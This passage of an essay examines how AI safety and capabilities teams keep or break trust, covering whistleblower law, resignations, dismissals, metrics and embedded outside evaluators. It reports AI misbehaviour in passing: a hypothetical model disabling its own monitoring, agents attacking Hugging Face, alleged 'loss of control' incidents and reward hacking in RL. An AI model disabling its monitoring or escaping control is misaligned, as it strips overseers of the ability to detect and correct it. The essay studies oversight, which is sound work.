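Handover rules probably get the least attention of these measures, though they take the least effort. Before a research or safety lead leaves, the two teams can list the promises still in force, including unwritten ones. The successor gets the list on the first day and has 30 days to reject any item, giving a reason. Everything else stays in force. An overlap of a few weeks would let the old lead explain what each promise has meant in practice. If a company closes a team, it should name someone to take over each promise made to that team.

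Suppose again that leads change every two years. If four out of five new leads ignore their predecessor's promises, h is 10% a quarter, and cooperation can survive a T of up to 11.9. If a handover list reduces that to one in five, h is 2.5%, and cooperation can survive a T of up to 18.6. A new lead could still choose to drop a promise, but would have to tell the other team within a month, while that team had time to change its plans.

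## How to handle disagreement that the teams cannot settle

Two teams can keep all their promises to each other and still disagree about whether a model is safe. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model switched off its own monitoring in 6 of 200 long tasks. The research lead has read the same transcripts and blames a bug in the test environment. The model launches on Thursday, and customers will run about 10,000 such tasks a day. If the evaluator is right, the model will switch off its monitoring about 300 times on the first day. The evaluator can take her objection to people with progressively more power over the decision, but each step will further strain her relationship with the research lead.

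### Objecting inside the company

She should start by arguing with the lead himself. If they disagree about a fact, they may be able to settle it in an afternoon by repairing the environment and running the 200 tasks again. A model with a true failure rate of 3% has only a 0.2% chance of passing all 200, so a run with no failures would be good evidence that he was right. Going to him first does almost no damage to trust, because he hears the objection before anyone else does. But they may agree on the 3% and still disagree about whether it is too high, and more testing won't settle that.

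If the lead still wants to launch, the colleague who objects can put her dissent in writing. This probably won't stop the launch unless the executive making the decision reads the note and agrees with her. The note is more useful later, when people want to know what the company knew. She should include a prediction that could prove her wrong, for example that monitoring will record at least 50 such cases in the first week. Her colleagues may feel that she is collecting evidence against them, especially if they first hear of the note after something has gone wrong. She can avoid most of this by showing the lead a draft and attaching his reply.

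She can also appeal to a safety committee or the board, which at some companies can delay the launch. The lead may reasonably resent this if he hears about it from the chief executive, so she should tell him first. The committee will know less than either of them and have little time, so she should ask it a specific question, such as whether to wait four days for the repaired test.

Going to the board can be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says the company fired him in 2024 on a pretext because he had taken security concerns to the board. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, finds his account credible. OpenAI has said those concerns did not lead to his dismissal. Whoever is right, employees who believe Aschenbrenner will hesitate to write to a director, and the board will hear about fewer concerns.

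### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, protects some employees of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. These companies may not punish them for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or certain colleagues with the power to investigate, and may not use a contract to stop them from reporting it.

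The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act, for instance by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

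Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to officers and directors. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without the report.

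The protection has large gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would cover the evaluator but probably not a colleague who works on pretraining. (An older California law protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law.) SB 53 does not protect disclosures to a journalist, on social media or to an outside evaluation organization such as METR. The evaluator's finding might not qualify either, because she would have to show a link between a model that switches off its monitoring and harm on the scale the law describes.

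The EU's whistleblower directive, which now covers breaches of the AI Act, goes further in some respects. It also protects contractors and former staff. It can protect someone who goes public if she has already reported the breach to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if the danger is imminent.

A confidential report damages trust less than a public one, but anonymity may not last. If only two people have seen the transcripts, the lead can guess who reported them. The company should tell managers in advance that trying to identify who made a report is misconduct.

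### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

The agreement that departing OpenAI staff had to sign to keep their shares forbade them to criticise the company or to mention that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, he had not known about the provision, and OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Piper then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. Within days, the company began releasing former staff from the terms.

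Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that July that some of its severance agreements had contained terms similar to OpenAI's, and said that people who had signed them were free to speak. Such agreements also make silence hard to interpret, because if 20 people leave a safety team without complaining, outsiders can't tell whether they were satisfied or had signed one.

In June 2024, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. Jacob Hilton, who had defended OpenAI's leaders two years earlier, signed by name. The letter argued that companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. It added that ordinary whistleblower laws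 were too weak because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal.

The signatories asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. A capabilities manager could fairly object that the employee would decide for herself when those channels had failed. Requiring the safety committee to answer every appeal within 30 days would help, because both sides would know when she had waited long enough.

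SB 53 has since met part of the request for anonymous reporting. It hasn't met the boldest one.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that more than 1,300 people signed, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, described the letter as a petition to the US government. She put the number of signatories at 1,386, which she guessed was 8–10% of all staff at the leading companies.

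A joint letter is probably the least damaging way to disagree in public. It reveals no company secrets, and this one asked the government to act instead of accusing a particular employer. It is also harder for a manager to sideline a hundred critics than one. But people can sign such a letter for different reasons, and it doesn't commit any company to anything. The signatures also don't show what the other 90% thought, who may have disagreed, been afraid to sign, or never seen the letter.

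The letter's central idea spread quickly. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Hugging Face attack had alarmed executives too, so they may have found in the letter a word for a view they were already forming.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a capabilities researcher, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but were locked in a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

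Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and shares don't begin to vest until six, so he gave up his equity. That makes his warning more believable. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. But he feared that it would cut corners as the pressure grew. His complaint was about the company's strategy, so no internal review of a particular model could have settled it.

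Two colleagues who were still at Anthropic supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* He also said the risk from present models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

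Hubinger and Marks may have done more for cooperation than Coxon. They told the public roughly what Coxon had said about the danger, and they can still read next month's evaluations and argue about the next model. Their posts also made it easier for junior colleagues to raise the same worry in meetings.

Resigning lets someone stop helping with work she thinks is wrong, but she also loses her access and her say. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told interviewers he had at first decided only to leave. If he had left quietly, outsiders would have learned nothing, because people also leave for better jobs, for independence, or because they have stopped trusting the leadership without objecting to any particular safety policy. Someone who plans to leave over a policy should first find out exactly what it is and object to it inside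 the company, since this may be enough.

A public resignation can also produce a new promise. After Jan Leike resigned and criticised OpenAI in May 2024, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they weren't sure when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). OpenAI had already disbanded Leike's team, but the remaining staff could quote that promise in later arguments about launch dates.

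Public resignations are becoming common enough to lose some of their effect. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described researchers leaving both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reported that David Robinson left OpenAI's safety systems team in late September and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous.

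### OpenAI's three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees who worked on safety for mishandling sensitive information. Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and had promoted a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that examined the attack. The third, Wang, had coined the term "pacing". *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026), an NPR story, gives their accounts.

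| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the employee | Employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had needed the access for earlier work and couldn't get the IT staff to remove it |

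Korbak says that OpenAI put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying he believes the real reason he was fired was that he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor its models. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three researchers wrote jointly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, denying that they were the source of an article about OpenAI's less monitorable designs. They wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives, and that Wang had told an executive when she opened a sensitive email by accident.

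OpenAI told NPR that each of them had violated its policies more than once, and the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote to staff that the company does not "terminate employees for raising concerns". KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*, which carries a BBC report, says the BBC understands that safety concerns were not the reason for the firings, but it doesn't name a source.

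Outsiders can't tell who is right. The company may have evidence that it can't publish for legal reasons or out of fairness to the people involved, as thezvi grants. That would explain its public silence, but not why, if Korbak's version is correct, it gave him no written account of what he had done. If colleagues respond by avoiding outside evaluators, the company will suffer too, because it had promised in September to give such evaluators more access.

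The letter asked OpenAI to keep that promise, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Agreeing is easy, but staff can check whether the company has met the third request by seeing whether it has given them clear rules. For example, a rule might say that a named contact may discuss anything in an agreed list of documents, and that she must ask a particular lawyer about everything else and can expect an answer within a day.

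SB 53 would protect only part of what the three describe. Korbak's warnings to his managers might count as protected reports if he had reasonable cause to link the loss of monitoring to a catastrophic risk, but his messages to METR would not. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and continue the company's model pause until independent oversight exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.

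### Where the split lies

A pretraining researcher's resignation over the dispute suggests that it doesn't run between safety teams and capabilities teams. Axios' November report, based on more than two dozen sources, also describes a division that doesn't follow team lines. In *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), employees at several companies said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and they disagreed about whether the problem of control was fixable.

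The report is good evidence that alarm is widespread among people who know about the unreleased models, but weaker evidence about what most staff think, since worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is also a good objection to the compromise some insiders prefer.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is among the most senior capabilities researchers. In *An Alien Mind*, published in September, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He also thought the strongest argument for continuing quickly was the need for powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI. He said OpenAI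 was directing its research towards AI that improves itself because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Nine days before he published the essay, OpenAI had begun training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra.

He went further on November 22. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next tokens probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its perplexity is

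(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Companies would have to test on the same text and correct for the different ways their models divide it into tokens.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that they won't cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that the plan doesn't say what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. Perplexity is also a poor measure of what a model learns later in RL, where it may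 become much better at hacking without predicting ordinary text any better. Still, Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although he thought they would show competitors where the company stood. His willingness to accept that disadvantage makes his proposal easier to believe than a general call for caution.

Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. The two chief executives, a chief scientist and many of their critics all say publicly that the industry should be able to slow down. They differ over what a company should do when its rivals haven't agreed to slow down. Coxon wanted researchers to demand different conditions now. Pachocki says OpenAI will hold off on further scaling on its own if necessary, but he puts more hope in common limits. Executives and researchers can share the same fears and still reach different conclusions, because an executive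 has to explain a lost quarter to investors, while a researcher may have to explain to herself why she trained the model.

A safety lead who treats capabilities researchers as opponents may overlook some of her best allies. And if the dispute is with the executives above both teams, better meetings between the teams won't settle it.

### The bargaining power of scarce researchers

Some AI researchers have real power over their employers because they are very hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to put safety first and embrace regulation to keep their best people. These researchers can also move to other AI companies. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work,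 left for Anthropic in August 2024 and joined Mira Murati's start-up six months later, according to Obsolete.

In the earlier example, the model brings in $50 million a week, so losing a researcher whose departure would delay it by three weeks costs the company $150 million. Losing the evaluator who found the monitoring problem might not delay it at all. Bargaining power therefore depends on how much the company needs someone for its products, not on how much they know about the danger. A safety team with a good argument and no leverage should try to persuade the people who run the training.

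Researchers seem to have used this power. Some of them openly criticised a pro-AI political group, and Brockman dropped plans to give it another $25 million. Employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. But Curi's sources said executives were also adapting to the political backlash against AI, so the companies might have partly changed their positions without pressure from staff.

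Policymakers complain that this makes the companies inconsistent, because they oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another. One person close to the Trump administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. Researchers at Anthropic likewise complicated its attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI replied that it values internal debate but bases its policy on what it sees in its own technology. (A White House official called the company an incredible partner.)

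The complaint is partly fair. An official who negotiates with an executive needs to know whether the company will stand by the agreement. But a company that changed its mind about regulation after its own agents had attacked other businesses was responding to evidence. The company could avoid some reversals by asking its researchers before it takes a public position, when their objections would do less damage.

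The October dismissals suggest that this power has limits. OpenAI dismissed all three people at once, though they were well known and central to its safety work.

### For and against public dissent

Speaking publicly can make a company keep a promise when private complaints have failed. OpenAI gave up its exit agreements after they became public, although some of its staff must have known about them for years. The possibility that someone will speak publicly can also keep an executive honest, even if no one does.

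However, a manager who expects a discussion to end up on X will include fewer people in it, and may leave safety staff out of early plans. Suppose managers tell the safety team about 40 problems a year and fix 60% of them, or 24. After a public dispute they fix a larger share but mention only 30, so they would have to fix 80% of those to reach 24 again. The dispute is worthwhile only if managers had been ignoring most of what they heard.

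The effect on colleagues' trust depends largely on what the employee reveals. Hubinger and Marks gave their opinions about the danger and about the company's lack of a plan. Any colleague who had shared an experimental result with them had no reason to regret it, but would have had one if they had published the result. An employee who wants to keep her colleagues' trust can say "I think this launch is a mistake" without giving the test scores, although outsiders will then find it harder to check her claim.

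A company can also make dissent easier by telling staff in writing which subjects they may discuss publicly without asking permission. These could include their own estimates of risk, their views on regulation and whether the company has kept its published commitments. Training methods, security flaws and other people's unpublished results would stay confidential. The evaluator in the example could then write publicly that she disagreed with Thursday's launch, and the research lead would know on Friday that she hadn't broken any promise to him.

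## How to judge whether the cooperation is holding, and repair it

Cooperation more often fades quietly than breaks down in a public dispute. Managers mention fewer problems and safety staff stop asking for things, which is harder for a company to notice than open disagreement. To notice it in time, the company needs a few numbers that both teams accept, and it should start collecting them before anyone is angry.

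### Five numbers an insider can collect

Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the results, perhaps in infrastructure or finance, could collect five measurements every quarter. The measurements below are for an invented company with a safety team of 30.

| Illustrative measure | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised compute that reached the safety team | 98% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Median days from a model being ready to safety staff using it | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
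| Findings that changed a decision, out of all findings | 10 of 40 | 9 of 36 | 8 of 25 | 7 of 18 |
| Overrulings with written reasons | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | No overrulings |
| Moves from safety to capabilities, and the other way | 2 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 3 and 0 | 4 and 0 |

By the end of the year, the safety team was getting models a week later than at the start and reporting fewer than half as many findings, and its people were leaving for the capabilities team. An executive could still present the year as a good one, because the team got its compute, every overruling came with reasons, and the share of findings that changed a decision rose from 25% to 39%. But that share may have risen because the team stopped raising problems unless it expected to win.

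The compute figure can be accurate without showing that, say, 90% of a quarter's chip-hours arrived in the last two weeks. A team short of engineers may also leave chips idle, which lets a manager argue that it never needed them. The record should therefore show what the team asked for, what it received each week and what it used.

The access delay should run from when the capabilities team first uses the model for its own work to when safety staff can run their tests at full speed, without tight usage limits. If it started when a manager declared the model ready, the manager could shorten it by declaring later. A median delay hides exceptions. If the safety team gets nine models after one day and a tenth after 30 days, the median is one day, even though the tenth model may be the dangerous one.

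Counting the findings that changed a decision gives too much weight to problems caught late. When the teams work together well, a safety researcher mentions a flaw at lunch and an engineer fixes it that afternoon, so it never reaches a decision-maker. It's also hard to know what would have happened without the finding, so an executive could write down what she intends to do before she reads the evaluation, and a colleague could later compare the note with what she did.

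If executives go a quarter without overruling the safety team, they may have agreed with it, the team may have stopped objecting, or someone may have persuaded the team to change its position before the meeting. Reading a few first drafts of the team's recommendations would help to tell these apart.

Moves in both directions are healthy, but a steady flow out of safety suggests that pay or prospects are better in capabilities. A small count can mislead, because if each move were equally likely to go either way, three moves would all go the same way a quarter of the time. Seven moves, as in the last two quarters of the table, would do so less than 2% of the time. A manager can also make the count look balanced by sending unwanted staff to the safety team.

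### What safety-climate surveys can predict

Managers can game any number that affects their promotion, so it helps to ask the staff as well. Factories, hospitals and nuclear plants have done this for decades. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea of a safety climate in *Safety Climate in Industrial Organizations* (1980), based on a survey of workers at 20 Israeli companies. A workplace's safety climate is the beliefs its people share about how much safety matters there, especially when it competes with other goals such as speed.

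In a typical survey, staff rate their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. Many American hospitals use a questionnaire from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Its topics include whether staff speak up when they see something that could harm a patient, and whether they feel that colleagues hold mistakes against them. The hospital compares the percentage of favourable answers in each unit with other units' results or with the previous survey. Researchers also check whether people in the same unit give similar answers, because an average of 3 could mean that everyone answered 3 or that half the staff answered 1 and half answered 5.

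These surveys predict accidents, but not very well. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), a meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues, found a correlation of about −0.24 between a workplace's safety climate and its later injuries (0 would mean no relationship, and −1 that a better climate always went with fewer injuries). The correlation between injuries and later climate was slightly stronger, at about −0.29, so a bad score partly reflects accidents that have already happened. Staff's view of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries more reliably than any other topic the surveys covered.

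A correlation of −0.24 means climate accounts for about 6% of the variation in injuries. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58% of workplaces in the worse half for climate would also be in the half with more injuries, compared with 42% of workplaces in the better half. This difference is useful for choosing which of 50 sites to inspect first, but it's a poor basis for declaring any one site safe.

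Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because the accidents that matter most there are rare. Stephanie Morrow and colleagues, in a 2014 article in *Safety Science*, compared survey answers from nearly all American nuclear plants with the plants' performance records. Plants with better answers tended to have better records at the time, but the link with later performance was weaker. No plant had a catastrophe, so the study had to rely on lesser events. A survey of the crew on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, weeks before it exploded in 2010, found that many workers feared reprisals for reporting problems. Nobody knows how many rigs with similar answers never exploded, so we can't tell how well such answers predict a disaster.

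An AI company could ask both teams the same questions, such as whether safety staff hear about strange results in time to act on them. If 85% of capabilities staff say yes and only 45% of safety staff do, managers learn more from the gap than from the overall average. In a team of 30, three people changing their minds moves the result by ten points, so a company should look for changes that last several quarters. It should also let someone outside management handle the answers, because staff who fear reprisals won't report that fear to their boss.

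### What outsiders can learn from documents and the press

Outsiders see none of this unless the company publishes it. System cards contain some evidence, and they are most believable when the company discloses something embarrassing, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they reported that graders had seen their models' reasoning. Readers can also check whether a card includes which version testers used and how long they had it. But the company writes the card, and its writers can't include a problem that the capabilities team never passed on.

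Outside reviewers can see somewhat more. When METR examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. By early November, METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, from August. Such reviews can test whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions, but they are less likely to reveal that an evaluator met resistance in getting that evidence.

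Press accounts have the opposite bias, because reporters cover disputes and rarely routine cooperation, such as an engineer handing over a snapshot on time. The most useful accounts contain a document or a number that the company could refute, such as the one-week test of GPT-4o. Lawsuits may eventually reveal more. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is only an allegation, but courts, unlike journalists, can order a company to hand over internal records.

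### Why departures need a base rate

When several safety researchers leave a company in the same year, outsiders often conclude that something has gone wrong. They should first work out how many would have left anyway. Suppose each of a team's 30 members has a 20% chance of leaving in an ordinary year, independently of the others. The probability that exactly k of them leave is

C(30, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(30 − k)

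where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 30. Six people leave in an average year. But nine or more leave in about 13% of years by chance, and twelve or more in about 1%. A journalist who follows ten such teams should expect at least one of them to lose nine or more people in about three years out of four, even if every company keeps all its promises.

| Yearly turnover in a team of 30 | Average departures | Chance of nine or more | Chance of twelve or more |
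|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 13% | 1% |
| 30% | 9 | 57% | 16% |
| 40% | 12 | 91% | 57% |

The answer depends heavily on the normal rate of departures, and AI researchers change jobs often. The best comparison is probably the capabilities team at the same company in the same year, because its members have similar shares and offers from rivals. If that team also lost 30% of its people, nine departures from the safety team are not unusual. People also leave in clusters, for example when their shares vest or when someone leaves to start a company and takes four friends along, so years with many departures are more common than the formula implies.

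Departures are still evidence of broken promises. Suppose broken promises double a team's turnover to 40%, and promises are broken in one year out of five. A year with nine or more departures then raises the probability of broken promises from 20% to about 64%. Anyone who treated such a year as proof that promises had been broken would be wrong about a third of the time.

It helps to know where people went after leaving the safety team. Someone who joins a rival's safety team still wants to do the work, which suggests the problem was the old employer or its pay. If most leavers give up safety research, they may have lost hope in the field or just be tired.

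The views of people who leave are also a biased sample. They can speak more freely than those who stay, but they may be defending a hard decision or promoting a new venture. Those who stay may be content, or may keep quiet because of their shares, their contracts or fear. After OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, he wrote that former colleagues worried about searches of their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his account, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Suppose six people leave the team of 30 and three of them criticise the company in public. Outsiders then hear only from those three, whose views could be held by just a tenth of the original team or by nearly all of it.

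### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, grades AI companies twice a year. For the latest edition, from summer 2026, seven outside experts scored nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a voluntary survey of the companies.

| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Existential safety |
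|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | F |

In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI fell from the C+ it received in the previous edition, but its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed to keep that grade, so the change may be trivial. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, which the reviewers called "moving goalposts".

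The index is most useful for judging cooperation at companies with low scores. A company that publishes almost nothing about its safety work gives outsiders no reason to think its safety team has any influence, and xAI's failing grade fits its former employees' description of a "dead org". High scores partly reflect good documentation. Seven experts reading policies and survey answers can tell whether a company has a rule about early access, but not whether a research lead obeys it. The July edition also came out too early to cover the training pauses of August and September.

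### Whether the embedded evaluators are in place

Evaluators who work inside a company could see much more of this. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to bring them into Anthropic and let them publish their key findings "without editorial control", and Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

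Anthropic's terms soon improved. On October 15 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

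OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Some evaluators at both companies have much less access than METR has at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
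| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, and whether monitors would notice | Restricted use of what employees say |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest RL run so far | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

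Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty directly, and Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* compares this arrangement with an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody with other significant business at an AI company should evaluate it. METR's work will therefore be the better test of Anthropic's promise.

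OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the group's access is not comparable to an employee's. The six-week pilot starts in early December and covers a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know roughly where the gaps are even if the public report is thin. The board's Safety and Security Committee will get the full, unredacted findings.

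The rules about talking to staff are the program's most serious weakness for judging whether the teams cooperate. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A safety researcher who isn't on the list therefore can't tell them in confidence that her manager broke a promise. Assessors also have no access to Slack, where the two teams have much of their daily contact. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

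Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site and had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents that they considered less reliable than people.

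The four OpenAI assessments cover models and monitors. As thezvi points out, none checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI could fix this at little expense by letting one assessor read the five internal measures and privately interview 20 people from each team. METR proposed private staff interviews in October.

### Repairing a broken promise

Suppose a company has guaranteed its safety team 500 chips. In the rush to finish a model, the head of research moves 300 of them to the capabilities team for six weeks and tells the safety team they are down for maintenance. A safety researcher then sees in the usage logs that the capabilities team was using them.

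The head of research should admit what he did, including the lie about maintenance. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim and colleagues had people judge a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the applicant was accused of incompetence, but a denial worked better for accusations of dishonesty. Denial did worse, however, if evidence of guilt came out later. Such evidence will probably come out at a company that keeps usage logs, so the head of research has a selfish reason to confess as well as a moral one.

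Better evidence supports returning the chips. *When Talk Is Not Cheap* (William Bottom and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment on cooperation after a betrayal. Apologies and explanations helped somewhat, but making amends with something of value helped significantly more. In the example, the safety team lost 302,400 chip-hours. An extra 300 chips for six weeks would replace those hours but not the lost time, so if the team's experiment was supposed to inform a release, the company should also postpone the release.

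The lie may do more lasting damage than the loss of the chips. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow studied a repeated game in which players decided whether to entrust money to a partner. Partners who had behaved badly could win back trust by behaving well for several rounds, and a promise to change sped this up. If they had also deceived the player, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and good behaviour. A research lead who needs the chips badly enough to break a promise should therefore at least take them openly.

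Next, the company should change the rule that made the breach possible. Besides requiring the chief executive's written approval, it could have the cluster automatically alert the safety team whenever anyone reassigns guaranteed chips. In experiments published in 2011, Kurt Dirks and colleagues found that compensation and new controls can restore trust, largely because people take them as signs of real regret. So if the head of research visibly resents the new rule, it may prevent another breach but not repair the relationship.

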